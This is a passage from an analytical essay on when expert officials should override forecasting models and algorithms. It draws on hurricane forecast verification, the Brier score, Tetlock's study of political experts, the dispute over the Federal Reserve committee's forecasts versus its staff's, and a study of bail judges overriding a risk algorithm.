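Psychologists long disagreed about how much such experience is worth. Daniel Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied its successes among firefighters and other people who decide under pressure. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough for present signs to predict later outcomes, and the person must have had the chance to learn these regularities through long practice and quick, clear feedback.

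A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker players often lose with good hands, but the better plays win more often in the long run, so players can learn them through practice. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, hold that experience teaches accurate lessons only when the task is predictable. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is not a reliable sign that a judgement is accurate. An official's certainty that the model is wrong therefore gives her employer little evidence that it is.

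Public offices differ widely on both conditions. A fire commander sees within minutes whether the water is working. *Expertise*, a set of teaching notes on decision-making, points out that judges get no rapid feedback on their parole decisions. The feedback they do get is one-sided, because a board that refuses parole never learns whether the prisoner would have reoffended. A minister in a new pandemic has had no practice. The emergency official has an advantage over the parole board because she learns whether the river rose regardless of what she decided, but serious floods are rare.

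Someone may also meet the conditions for only part of the job. The river official can compare the model's forecast of the water level with the gauge every morning, so after a few years she knows how it tends to err at ordinary heights. But she has not learned from those comparisons when a levee gives way. Her doubt about the forecast level therefore deserves more trust than her doubt about the levee, even though she may feel equally sure of both.

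### Hurricane forecasters against their models

Hurricane forecasters meet both conditions unusually well. Every six hours, the National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position and maximum wind at intervals up to five days ahead. Its specialists consult many models and may depart from all of them. After the season, the centre compares every forecast with a reconstruction of what the storm did. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) covers 2025, the first season in which the centre used machine-learned models in its operations.

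The table gives the average error in the forecast position of Atlantic storms, in nautical miles. The "corrected consensus" is a formula that combines several models according to their past performance and adjusts for their known biases.

| Hours ahead | Official forecast | Google DeepMind | Corrected consensus | US global physics model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 46.0 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 78.9 |
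| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 87.4 | 128.6 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 | 362.3 |

DeepMind's errors were 15 to 18 per cent smaller than those of the official forecasts at every interval from 24 to 72 hours. That seems more than slight, though Cangialosi and colleagues write that DeepMind "slightly outperformed" the official forecasts up to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, its errors were 27 per cent smaller at four days and 22 per cent smaller at five. The Atlantic comparison includes only 59 forecasts at five days, and many of the longest forecasts concern the same storms. But Lowry reports that the lead continued into the next season, with DeepMind's errors across the Atlantic and Pacific up to 30 per cent smaller than the official ones at five days by early September 2026.

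With hindsight, forecasters would have placed most Atlantic storms more accurately in 2025 by strictly following DeepMind. Nobody had good grounds to order this in advance, because the model had no operational record at the centre, and the centre's own forecasts had set accuracy records at every interval the year before, according to the previous edition of the *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025). A cautious agency that wanted a rule would probably have chosen a consensus formula. The official forecasts beat the corrected consensus by a small margin at most intervals in 2025, and over 2023–2025 they were about as skilful as the best consensus models, so the specialists' discretion added little to a good formula, at least for storm position.

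The official forecasters did better on storm strength. In the Atlantic, their errors were similar to DeepMind's, and in the eastern Pacific they were smaller at every forecast interval. Forecasters find it hardest to predict rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots in a day. In both basins, they caught a larger share of these episodes between 2023 and 2025 than the models available to them at the time. They also scored higher on an index that penalises misses and false alarms equally. DeepMind's model was available for only the last of those three seasons, so it may yet remove this advantage. For now, forecasters' discretion seems most valuable in dangerous cases that an average over all storms partly hides.

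Lowry also explains that the centre knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadiness, because people organising a large evacuation cannot change their plans every six hours. Dan Brown, the centre's operations chief, says in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. Specialists smooth out these jumps and use live aircraft and satellite data on the storm's structure. A formula could do some of the smoothing, and Brennan cited the steadiness of machine-learned models as a reason for following them on Isaias.

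In 2026 the centre added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus formulas, turning part of what its forecasters had learned into a rule. The flood agency could similarly write a rule for water seeping through the levee. The forecasters' judgement helped the centre recognise a good new model within a season, but as the formulas get better, overriding them will improve the forecast less often.

### How to measure an appreciation of doubt

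The centre can learn from a position error how wrong a forecaster was, but not whether she knew how wrong she might be. To learn that, it needs her to state probabilities so that it can check their *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent of them happen.

The Hurricane Center's staff do this when they judge how likely a patch of disturbed weather is to become a tropical cyclone. They made 664 such forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025. The two-day forecasts were generally well calibrated, but when the seven-day forecasts gave a chance of 10 to 30 per cent, cyclones formed more often than that.

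The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, reduces such a record to one number. For each forecast, one takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and squares it. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. Suppose that events of a certain kind happen 75 per cent of the time. Someone who always says 95 per cent has an expected score of

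0.75 × 0.05² + 0.25 × 0.95² = 0.2275.

Someone who says 75 per cent has an expected score of

0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75² = 0.1875.

In general, if the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *f*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event. The second is the penalty for misstating the event's probability, here 0.2² = 0.04. The penalty disappears only when *f* equals *p*, so a forecaster who wants the best expected score should report the probability she believes.

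A perfectly calibrated model can still miss differences between cases that an official would notice. Suppose a model forecasts a 75 per cent chance in every case, and the events happen 75 per cent of the time. In half the cases the true chance is 90 per cent, and in the other half, where a faulty gauge distorts the forecast, it is 60 per cent. The model's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.1875. An official who can tell the two groups apart forecasts 90 or 60 per cent accordingly and scores 0.165. A colleague who distrusts all models lowers every forecast to 65 per cent and scores 0.1975, so would have done better by following the model. An agency that keeps these scores can tell whether an official knows when to doubt a model or distrusts it in every case.

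Scores also need to account for how hard the forecasts were, or a manager who looks only at a target may blame staff for a hard season. The centre's average error for the strength of Atlantic storms two days ahead was 13.7 knots in 2025, 37 per cent above the average of the previous five years and well above its official target of 10. But the error of a simple baseline, which uses only a storm's recent behaviour and the history of similar storms, rose by 40 per cent. The official forecasts were 41 per cent better than this baseline, compared with 39 per cent over the previous five years, so the forecasters had not become worse.

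### Political experts

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) shows how badly experts can forecast when the conditions for learning are poor. From the 1980s to 2003, Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. Many questions asked whether something, such as a country's growth or a party's share of seats, would increase, decrease or stay about the same. On average, the experts did about as well as someone who gave every outcome an equal chance, and years of experience made little difference. Outcomes they called impossible happened roughly 15 per cent of the time.

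Long-range political forecasting offers few stable patterns to learn, and the feedback is slow and easy to explain away. Experts whose forecasts failed often said they had been nearly right, or wrong only about the timing. An official who doubts an agency's forecast of how a new benefit will affect employment in ten years is in a position closer to theirs than to a hurricane forecaster's.

Tetlock called experts who explained most things with one big idea "hedgehogs", and those who drew on many ideas and readily admitted exceptions "foxes". The foxes were better calibrated and more accurate than the hedgehogs, but they did worse than the best statistical models. Appreciating doubt can therefore make someone a better forecaster than her colleagues, but still not good enough to override a formula.

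### Whether selection finds these people

Knight's argument requires employers to prefer the fox, but experiments suggest that many people prefer the hedgehog's manner. In 2004, Paul Price and Eric Stone asked people to compare two imaginary financial advisers, one well calibrated and the other overconfident. Participants tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think that he knew more. Cameron Anderson and colleagues found in 2012 that overconfident members of work groups seemed more competent to the others and gained higher status. None of these participants was appointing a public official, and a careful panel with access to past results might do better. Still, the findings are a reason to doubt the intuitive sense of personality that Knight thought employers mostly rely on.

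Tetlock found that the political experts whom the media consulted most were more overconfident than their less famous colleagues. A minister who looks for a well-known adviser may therefore find someone who appreciates doubt less than an obscure adviser would.

People who appreciate doubt have reasons to hide it. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2011) argues that scientists reward strong, novel findings and that the public rewards simple analyses with clear recommendations. He repeats a story, perhaps apocryphal, that when an economist gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range, Johnson told him to give a single number instead.

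Manski's main example is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of proposed US laws. In March 2010 it told Congress that health-care reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The 25-page letter expressed no uncertainty about this figure, and the press largely accepted it, but for the following decade the office gave only a broad range. Manski finds it unreasonable for uncertainty to begin suddenly in the eleventh year. After talking to the office's staff, he is confident that the director knew the ten-year figure was a rough estimate at best but felt bound by established practice. If so, the director appreciated the doubt, but members of Congress could not have learned from his letter that he did.

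Some economic consultants defend the practice by claiming that policymakers cannot cope with ranges. Manski replies that most people give sensible probabilities when researchers ask for them, and that policymakers are unlikely to be less capable. He admits that the office has an admirable reputation for impartiality and that leaving its methods alone is tempting, but he fears that its reputation will suffer once someone attacks the false precision. In *The lure of incredible certitude* (2019), he concludes that such claims of certainty are appealing in limited contexts at most.

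Confidence loses some of its appeal when people can check whether it is justified. In an experiment that Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues published in 2007, mock jurors at first found a confident witness more credible than a hesitant one. After learning that both had made a mistake, they found the witness who had been unsure on that point more credible. Forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015 offer more direct support for Knight. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues picked out the top 2 per cent of forecasters by their Brier scores, and most of them continued to do very well the following year. This suggests that employers can find people with good judgement by selecting on scored forecasts.

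It is difficult to collect enough forecasts to judge a candidate by their score. Suppose two candidates forecast the same independent events, each with a true chance of 75 per cent. One always says 95 per cent and the other always says 75. The overconfident candidate scores better whenever fewer than 15 per cent of the events fail to happen. After one event, the chance that the overconfident candidate is ahead is 75 per cent, so an employer who trusts the score will probably choose the wrong person. The chance is still 24 per cent after ten events and just under 5 per cent after fifty. The Hurricane Center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in the quiet season of 2025, although forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm are far from independent. An emergency official who faces two serious flood warnings a year would need 25 years to face fifty.

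## What the Federal Reserve's committee adds to its staff's forecasts

The US central bank has a long record by which to judge its officials, whereas a flood agency may wait decades for enough floods to judge its own. Since 1979, the bank's senior policymakers have forecast the economy after seeing a forecast by their staff. Researchers have compared both forecasts with what happened and reached opposite conclusions about whether the policymakers add anything to the staff's work.

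### Who forecasts what

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets US interest rates. Its members are the seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board in Washington and the presidents of the twelve regional Reserve Banks, though only twelve of them vote at any one meeting. About a week before each meeting, the Board's economists give the members a detailed forecast, long known as the Greenbook, which the Fed keeps from the public for five years. These economists use models, but James Bullard, then president of the St. Louis Reserve Bank, points out in *Discussion of Ellison and Sargent* (Bullard, 2009) that they adjust the results heavily by judgement. A committee member who departs from the Greenbook is therefore setting her experience against that of specialists who have already adjusted their models' results.

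From July 1979 the members also forecast inflation, unemployment and growth for a report to Congress, each February for the current year and each July for the current and next years. They had the Greenbook in front of them, and could revise their forecasts for about a week after the meeting. The Fed published the range of their forecasts and a "central tendency", which usually leaves out the three highest and three lowest. Researchers treat its midpoint as the committee's forecast.

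Members who copied the Greenbook would have forecast as accurately as the staff, so the comparison measures how much their departures from it improved or worsened their forecasts.

### The case against the committee

Romer and Romer (2008), in *The FOMC versus the Staff*, took the forecasts made between 1979 and 2001, 68 for each variable, and estimated the equation

*X* = *a* + *bS* + *cP* + *e*,

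where *X* is the actual outcome, *S* the staff's forecast, *P* the policymakers' forecast and *e* the remaining error. The weight *c* is the one that matters. If it is positive, outcomes tend to be higher when the committee's forecast is higher, even among cases where the staff's forecast is the same, so the committee knows something that the staff do not.

| | Weight on staff | Weight on committee | Staff's mean squared error | Committee's mean squared error |
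|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1.10 | −0.10 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Unemployment | 0.97 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Growth | 0.25 | 0.63 | 2.10 | 1.99 |

Someone with both forecasts of inflation or unemployment would have done better to use the staff's and ignore the committee's. For growth, the committee's forecast gets slightly more weight when the two are combined, but neither weight differs reliably from zero. The committee's inflation forecasts were less accurate than the staff's by a statistically clear but not large margin, with a typical error of about 0.94 percentage points against 0.84.

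The committee seems to have improved. Its weight for growth rose from −0.03 in the forecasts up to July 1990 to 1.74 in those from February 1991. Its weight for unemployment rose from −0.66 to 0.35, though neither figure is reliably different from zero. Its weight for inflation stayed negative throughout. Romer and Romer mention one possible reason for the improvement, which is that more economists and professional forecasters had joined the committee.

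Members also seem to have acted on their disagreements with the Greenbook. In earlier work, the Romers estimated how the Fed normally changes its interest rate in response to the staff's forecast, and treated the rest of each change as a policy "shock". When the committee's inflation forecast was one percentage point above the staff's, the interest rate rose by about 0.3 points more than usual. The estimate is imprecise, and gaps that large were rare. A gap of one standard deviation, 0.28 points, corresponds to a shock of less than a tenth of a point.

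From this they proposed that the staff present policy options with a forecast outcome for each. The committee would choose among the options according to its own values, but would adhere strictly to the forecasts. Under such a rule, the emergency official in the river town could say how much she minds an unnecessary evacuation, but could not question the agency's figure of 5 per cent.

Franses, McAleer and Legerstee (2008), in *Does the FOMC Have Expertise, and Can It Forecast?*, doubt that 68 observations can support such a strong conclusion. The staff's and committee's forecasts have a correlation of 0.99 for inflation and unemployment and 0.97 for growth, which makes it hard to estimate a separate weight for each. When they applied a method that allows for error in the measured committee forecast, the weights for inflation became 4.77 on the staff and −3.64 on the committee, which no sensible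 forecaster would use. The committee was slightly more accurate on both unemployment and growth by median squared error, which a few large misses affect less than the mean. They call the two sets of forecasts "equally good or equally bad". They also conclude that the committee has significant expertise, because adding earlier forecasts and recent economic data to the current Greenbook predicts the committee's forecasts better than using the Greenbook alone. But this shows only that members add something of their own, which may not be helpful.

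### A forecast that nobody expects to come true

In *A defence of the FOMC*, Ellison and Sargent (2009) accept the Romers' numbers but reject judging the committee's forecasts against the staff's on accuracy. They suggest that the staff try to predict what will happen, while the committee, which doubts the staff's model, publishes the worst-case forecasts on which it bases its policy.

This would matter in the flood example if an inquiry found the official's worst-case figure of 28 per cent in her log and scored it as a prediction. If the agency's 5 per cent is right, her expected Brier score would be 0.100 against the agency's 0.048, so she would look about twice as bad a forecaster as the agency's model, even though she believed its forecast.

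Ellison and Sargent tested whether a committee of this kind would produce the Romers' results by putting one in a small model of the economy. In the model, inflation rises when unemployment falls below a "natural" rate. This rate drifts over time and nobody can observe it, so policymakers have to infer it from imperfect measures of inflation and unemployment. The committee wants inflation close to 2 per cent, low unemployment and no abrupt changes of policy. It chooses its policy against an imaginary opponent like the one behind the multiplier criterion. The opponent can distort both how the economy moves from one period to the next and the estimate of its current state, but it faces a penalty for each distortion. The staff's forecast is what the model predicts under the committee's policy. The committee's forecast is what the model predicts under the same policy with the opponent's distortions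 included.

They then simulated 68 periods and ran the Romers' regression on the results. For inflation the weights were 1.22 on the staff and −0.16 on the committee, and for unemployment 1.02 and −0.15, close to the estimates from the real data. In a representative simulation, the staff's mean squared error was 3.36 for inflation and 2.80 for unemployment, compared with 4.26 and 3.34 for the committee. The committee's forecasts are bound to be less accurate on average, because the staff's model generates the data and any departure from the best forecast adds error. The committee is still behaving sensibly, since it cannot know that the model is right. The link to policy also appears in the simulation. Because the committee responds to its worst case, a policy "shock" calculated by removing only the influence of the staff's forecast will be correlated with the gap between the staff's and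 committee's forecasts.

However, the simulated committee is much more fearful than the real one. When the staff's forecast is the best possible, the committee's extra squared error should roughly equal the average squared gap between the two forecasts. In the simulation, that extra error is 0.90 for inflation and 0.54 for unemployment, which implies typical gaps of about 0.95 and 0.73 points, three times the real ones. Gaps of the real size should have added about 0.10 to the committee's squared error for inflation and 0.06 for unemployment. The actual increases were 0.18 and 0.03. Doubt can more than account for the unemployment result, but it leaves a good part of the inflation result unexplained.

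Most of that remainder comes from a bias that the staff and the committee shared. Between 1979 and 2001 the staff overpredicted inflation by 0.25 percentage points on average, and the committee's forecasts were even higher.

### What the average gaps imply

A worst-case forecast should differ from the staff's in a consistent direction. On average, the committee's inflation forecast was 0.13 percentage points above the staff's, and its unemployment forecast was 0.06 percentage points below. Higher inflation is easy to understand as a worst case, but lower unemployment seems like a good outcome.

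Ellison and Sargent answer that a worst case is a whole path of inflation and unemployment over time. In their model, high inflation combined with low unemployment a year from now strongly signals lasting trouble, with large swings in both to follow. The worst path can therefore start with low unemployment and reach high unemployment later.

They looked for degrees of doubt that would reproduce both gaps. Two numbers control the doubt, and as with *T* in the multiplier criterion, a higher number means more trust. They found a match at 76,383 for the way the economy moves and 238 for the estimate of its present state. The committee's inflation forecast is higher than the staff's at every setting short of breakdown, so the inflation gap barely narrows the choice. The choice depends mainly on the unemployment gap, which changes sign between settings. A gap of the observed kind requires great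 trust in the dynamics and serious doubt about the present state. The river official would be in this position if she trusted the agency's equations for how water travels downstream but suspected that the upstream gauge was misreading today's level.

This fits Bullard's description of the meetings he took part in. He says that "forecasting is tracking", meaning that members mostly discuss the current state of the economy because forecasts further ahead are little more than a slow return to normal.

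The fit is only weak evidence that the committee worries most about the present state of the economy, though it may well do so. The model matched two averages using two adjustable numbers, so only the sign of the inflation gap was a real prediction. Ellison and Sargent also made the natural rate of unemployment less persistent than they had first estimated, because with the original estimates breakdown covers a wide range of settings and the model hardly produces noticeable gaps. The average unemployment gap of 6 basis points would be only about two standard errors from zero even if all 68 forecasts were independent, which they are not.

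### Can the defence fail?

According to its abstract, the published version, *A Defense of the FOMC* (Ellison and Sargent, 2012), defends the committee "by assuming" that the committee's forecasts depict a worst case. This assumption is worrying because, if an inaccurate forecast can always be a worst case, no record of bad forecasting could count against the people who made it. Good forecasting would not refute the defence either, since a committee that doubts a faulty model will sometimes be right.

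Members do not say that they publish worst cases, and Ellison and Sargent concede in their 2009 paper that members are unlikely to say so, given how policymakers communicate. The paper instead cites Vincent Reinhart, a former director of monetary affairs at the Fed, who said that members "can be bad forecasters and good policymakers" if their diverse views inform the choice of policy. But diverse views are different from worst cases, and Reinhart's remark would be just as true of a committee whose members all published their honest best guesses.

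Both sides cite the transcripts of the committee's meetings. Romer and Romer read those of three meetings at which the committee's inflation forecast was far from the staff's and policy moved in the direction of the gap. In July 1979 members feared more inflation than the staff did, and kept policy tight. In February 1982 the gap was similar, but members mostly discussed the growth of the money supply. The committee overrode the staff most clearly in February 1991, when member after member called the staff too optimistic about growth. One of them, Edward Boehne, said he would rather provide too much stimulus than too little, and Ellison and Sargent count his remark as evidence for their view.

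The chairman, Alan Greenspan, also spoke of lowering interest rates as "insurance". But he disagreed with the Greenbook because he thought its inflation forecast was too high, judging by the prices he saw inside companies and by what people told him. He was making an ordinary prediction from private information. Inflation that time turned out closer to the committee's forecast than to the staff's, though in 1979 and 1982 it was closer to the staff's. So in the case that best supports experienced judgement, the chairman relied mainly on what he thought he knew about inflation, and little on worst-case reasoning.

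Bullard prefers Ellison and Sargent's account to the Romers', but he questions why members would publish worst cases. The projections are meant partly to tell the public what to expect, and worst cases would confuse that message. The committee could instead ask its staff to calculate them. He also suspects that members would eventually learn that pessimism does not help. This last objection is less persuasive, because the fact that a worst case has not happened does not show that guarding against it was a mistake.

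He argues against the Romers that members forecast assuming "appropriate monetary policy", the policy each thinks best, whereas the staff have to assume a particular path for interest rates. This is true of recent projections, but Marquez and Kalfa (2021), in *The Forecasts of Individual FOMC Members*, date the instruction to assume appropriate policy to 2007, six years after the Romers' data end.

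A related problem does affect the older data. As *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) points out, the committee uses the staff's forecasts to set policy, and policy then changes the inflation that the staff were forecasting. Likewise, if committee members foresee high inflation and raise interest rates enough to prevent it, their own forecast will look wrong. The river official does not face this problem, since evacuating the town does not lower the river. But the policy shocks that the Romers connect with these gaps were mostly small, so feedback probably explains only a little of the committee's poor record on inflation.

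### A more ordinary explanation

The committee publishes its forecasts at once, while the staff's forecasts, known as the Greenbook, stay private. *Do central banks' forecasts take into account public opinion and views?* (Nunes, 2013) starts from this difference and compares both sets of forecasts with those from the White House and a survey of professional forecasters. On average, the committee's figures fell between the Greenbook and the White House for all three variables. Whether the White House's forecast was above or below the Greenbook was enough, alone, to predict the direction of the committee's departure from the Greenbook about three times in four.

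Members behaved as if they gave the White House's inflation forecast a weight of about a quarter, when a weight of almost exactly zero would have made their own forecast most accurate. This weighting reproduces the Romers' finding on inflation without invoking a worst case. It also accounts for the average gaps between the committee's forecasts and the staff's, because the White House, like the committee, forecast higher inflation and lower unemployment than the staff.

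Nunes does not claim that outside forecasts caused the committee's departures from its staff's forecasts, since members may have shared other forecasters' views. He regards his account as compatible with Ellison and Sargent's. But if the similarity came from a common fear of the worst, the White House and private firms would also have to be publishing worst cases. Private forecasters do not set policy and have no reason to do that, and a president's advisers would probably err towards good news. It seems simpler to explain the figures up to 2001 by supposing that members gave somewhat too much weight to respectable outside opinion. If so, their departures reflected other people's judgement at least as much as their own experience.

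### When the committee does better

The improvement that the Romers saw after 1991 seems to have lasted. Binder and Wetzel (2018), in *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited*, find that policymakers have improved on the staff's forecasts in more recent years, and that they add more when economic conditions are unfavourable or uncertain. They also mention earlier research suggesting that judgemental adjustments may be especially valuable when events lack close historical precedents (passage reproduced on the economics blog The Unassuming Economist, 2018).

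This finding is the best evidence in the dispute for the value of experienced doubt, because a model fitted to the past should be least reliable in bad or uncertain times. But a forecaster who is always gloomy will also score well in bad times without any special insight, so the finding supports the committee's judgement only to the extent that members could tell, when they made their forecasts, that the times were bad or uncertain. It still counts against the most pessimistic reading of the Romers' results, that members should never depart from the Greenbook.

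Filippou, Mitchell and Nguyen (2023), in a paper also called *The FOMC versus the Staff*, applied language-processing methods to almost 40 years of committee meeting transcripts and staff Greenbooks. What members said about risks helped to explain extreme outcomes, especially for growth and unemployment, even after accounting for the staff's text and figures.

Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026), in *Reading the Room with AI*, used the minutes, which the Fed publishes three weeks after each meeting. They tested what would improve a statistical forecast of growth, based on 123 economic series, for the quarters from late 2008 to early 2026. Neither the committee's published projections nor its official statement on the balance of risks helped. An index of disagreement that members voiced but did not carry into their votes reduced the forecast's error by 4 to 6 per cent, and it still helped when the model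 included the staff's own forecast. They had fixed their main tests in advance, which makes the result more credible, but another of their measures of disagreement did not reproduce it.

Members know something about growth that the staff's forecast leaves out, so the Romers' proposal would discard information if it also ended the debate about the forecast. But when members disagreed more, growth tended to be higher than the public data implied, which is not what we would expect if their disagreement reflected fear of the worst. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (University of Texas, 2025) attributes disagreement on the committee mainly to different mental models of the economy, such as how strongly interest rates affect prices compared with output, and not to different goals or information. This evidence suggests that the members' doubt consists largely of competing models held by different members,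 and that the published midpoint leaves most of it out.

### The inflation of 2021 and 2022

US inflation rose sharply in 2021, and according to the economist Mickey Levy no member of the committee came close to anticipating it. As late as December 2021 the members projected that inflation would fall steeply over the next two years, even with interest rates below the rate of inflation. If the committee had been publishing worst cases for inflation, its projections would have been too high. Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, later said that the committee had "bet the farm on the transitory story" and should have asked what to do if it proved false. He was describing a lack of the caution that Ellison and Sargent attribute to the committee.

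Davis (2023), in *Comments by Steven J. Davis on "The Fed**: Bad Forecasts and Misguided Monetary Policy"*, argues that the Fed has an incentive to shade its published inflation projections downwards, most of all when inflation threatens. People who expect high inflation ask for higher wages and charge higher prices, so a low official forecast can itself help to hold inflation down. Davis thinks that people tend to believe what is comfortable and suits their goals, and that pressure to conform inside the Fed made this worse. He does not accuse members of misstating their beliefs.

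The episode provides little evidence about the years up to 2001, when members forecast under different instructions. A projection that assumes the best policy tends towards good results, so it is least plausible to interpret the forecasts made since 2007 as worst cases. Researchers cannot yet fully compare the members' forecasts with the staff's, because the Federal Reserve publishes the Greenbook after a five-year delay. If the staff were as wrong as the members, the committee's mistake was to trust a shared forecast too much.

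### Telling doubt from error

The simplest remedy would be to ask each member for both the outcome she thinks most likely and the bad outcome she wants policy to withstand. Researchers could compare the first with what happened and check whether policy responded to the second. If the members' most likely outcomes were still less accurate than the Greenbook's forecasts, worst-case reasoning could not explain the difference. The river official could likewise write both 5 and 28 per cent in her log before the night is over.

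*Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (2019) found that the staff's growth forecasts from 1967 to 2015 behave like forecasts of the average outcome. They fail as forecasts of the single most likely outcome, though the staff typically view them that way. The average and the most likely outcome differ whenever bad surprises tend to be larger than good ones, so a committee member and the staff could hold identical beliefs and still publish different numbers if one reported the average and the other the most likely outcome.

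Davis proposes that members forecast under three interest-rate paths that the staff would specify. This would remove the confusion over which policy each forecast assumes and show whether members disagree with the staff about the economy or only about what the Fed will do.

Researchers can also test Ellison and Sargent's account on existing forecasts. If members are mainly unsure about the current state of the economy, their forecasts should differ most from the Greenbook when the latest figures are least reliable, and the gap should narrow once statisticians have revised those figures. Copying the White House would not produce this pattern. The Fed releases each member's forecasts by name after ten years, so the test can use individual forecasts instead of a midpoint. One early sign is unfavourable to the account. In the named forecasts from 1992 to 2007, Marquez and Kalfa find that the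 presidents of the St. Louis and Minneapolis banks predicted about a quarter of a point more inflation than the Board's governors did. A lasting fear of inflation or a lasting mistake could explain that difference, but doubt that varies with the quality of the data could not.

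## Do officials improve on the algorithm? Bail judges and tax officials

The Fed's committee gave researchers only 68 forecasts of each variable over more than two decades. A busy bail court decides that many cases within a few days, and a city's tax officials may value tens of thousands of properties in one census. With so many cases, researchers can test more directly whether officials make better decisions than a formula would.

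### Clinicians against formulas

Psychologists studied this question first. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which clinicians and a simple formula predicted the same outcome, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. The formula almost always did at least as well. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies from medicine and psychology. The formula was more accurate in 63, the two were about equal in 65, and the clinicians were more accurate in only 8. Grove and Meehl attributed such exceptions partly to chance and partly to clinicians having more information than the formula.

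If a formula and a clinician perform equally well, the formula is the better choice if it is cheaper to use. But most of these studies compare a clinician working alone with a formula working alone. An official who can override an algorithm sees its recommendation and departs from it only in some cases, so she could in principle do better than either a person or a formula alone.

Meehl described a case in which a person clearly should overrule a formula. Suppose the formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but anyone can see that the professor will probably stay home. Meehl worried that clinicians would see such exceptions too often, and treat an odd remark or a nervous manner as if it were as decisive as a broken leg.

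Few of the facts officials notice are as decisive as a broken leg. The seepage the river official saw on the levee raised her estimate of the flood risk only from 8 to 13 per cent. This justified an override because a missed flood does so much harm, even though she could still expect the town to stay dry.

### How often an override has to be right

When there are only two possible decisions, every override either corrects an error or introduces one. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, overrides help only when the algorithm is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. If the algorithm errs in 20 per cent of all cases, the official has to find a group of cases in which it errs more than 2.5 times as often as usual.

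Suppose this algorithm handles 1,000 cases and makes 200 errors, and an official overrides it in 100 of them.

| Overridden cases in which the algorithm was wrong | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, as if she had picked them at random | 20 | 80 | 260 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| 70 | 70 | 30 | 160 |

An official who overrides the algorithm at random makes decisions considerably worse. Even one with the skill to find cases where the algorithm errs twice as often as usual can do harm. If the usual error rate is 20 per cent, every 100 of her overrides correct 40 errors and introduce 60 new ones. The task gets harder as the algorithm improves. If it errs in only 10 per cent of cases, she has to find cases where it errs at least five times as often to avoid doing harm.

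Unequal costs change the standard. Suppose that failing to act when action was needed costs *a*, and acting needlessly costs *b*. Overriding a recommendation not to act then pays when the chance that action is needed exceeds

*b*/(*a* + *b*).

In the evacuation example, *a* is 100 − 10 = 90 and *b* is 10, so the break-even chance is again 10 per cent. The official's evacuations could be needless eight times out of ten and still be worth ordering. An agency that only counts how often overrides are right would wrongly conclude that she has poor judgement.

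### Scoring a decision when nobody sees the alternative

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial. If the judge detains someone whom an algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned to court. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*. Comparing outcomes among released defendants doesn't solve it, because the judges chose whom to release.

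Another difficulty is that judges may override the algorithm for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A judge who thinks the algorithm's cut-off is too strict will release more people than it recommends, even if she fully agrees with its ranking of defendants by risk.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, avoided both problems. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic region. A formula there uses facts such as age and criminal record to give each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of failing to appear in court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detaining everyone who scores 6 for new arrest, about 16 per cent of defendants, and releasing the rest, usually with regular check-ins.

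Judges may override the algorithm for any reason. They detained 12 per cent of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released, and released 54 per cent of those it would have detained. They usually decide from a written report before the hearing, which takes place by video and generally lasts less than five minutes. The report includes facts that the algorithm does not use, such as a detailed description of the charge, whether the defendant has a telephone, and any warning from the court's own staff. The law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, so researchers can assess their decisions by a single standard.

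To remove the effect of a judge's leniency, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80 per cent of defendants, they ask what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. The judge's result is

*M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm),

where *M* is the share of released defendants who go on to commit misconduct. A positive number means that the judge picked worse people to release than the algorithm would have. A judge who differs from the algorithm only in leniency scores zero.

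The algorithm's figure still requires the missing outcomes. The researchers rely on the court's rota, which assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so all judges see similar defendants. If one judge released everybody below a certain score, the misconduct rate among those people would be the true average for everyone below that score. Several judges come close to this. The researchers plot each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate, draw a line through the points, and read off its value at a release rate of 100 per cent. This method gives estimated misconduct rates of 14.7 per cent for all defendants and 13.8 per cent for those whom the algorithm recommends releasing. They repeat it for other cut-offs to get a figure for the algorithm at every judge's release rate.

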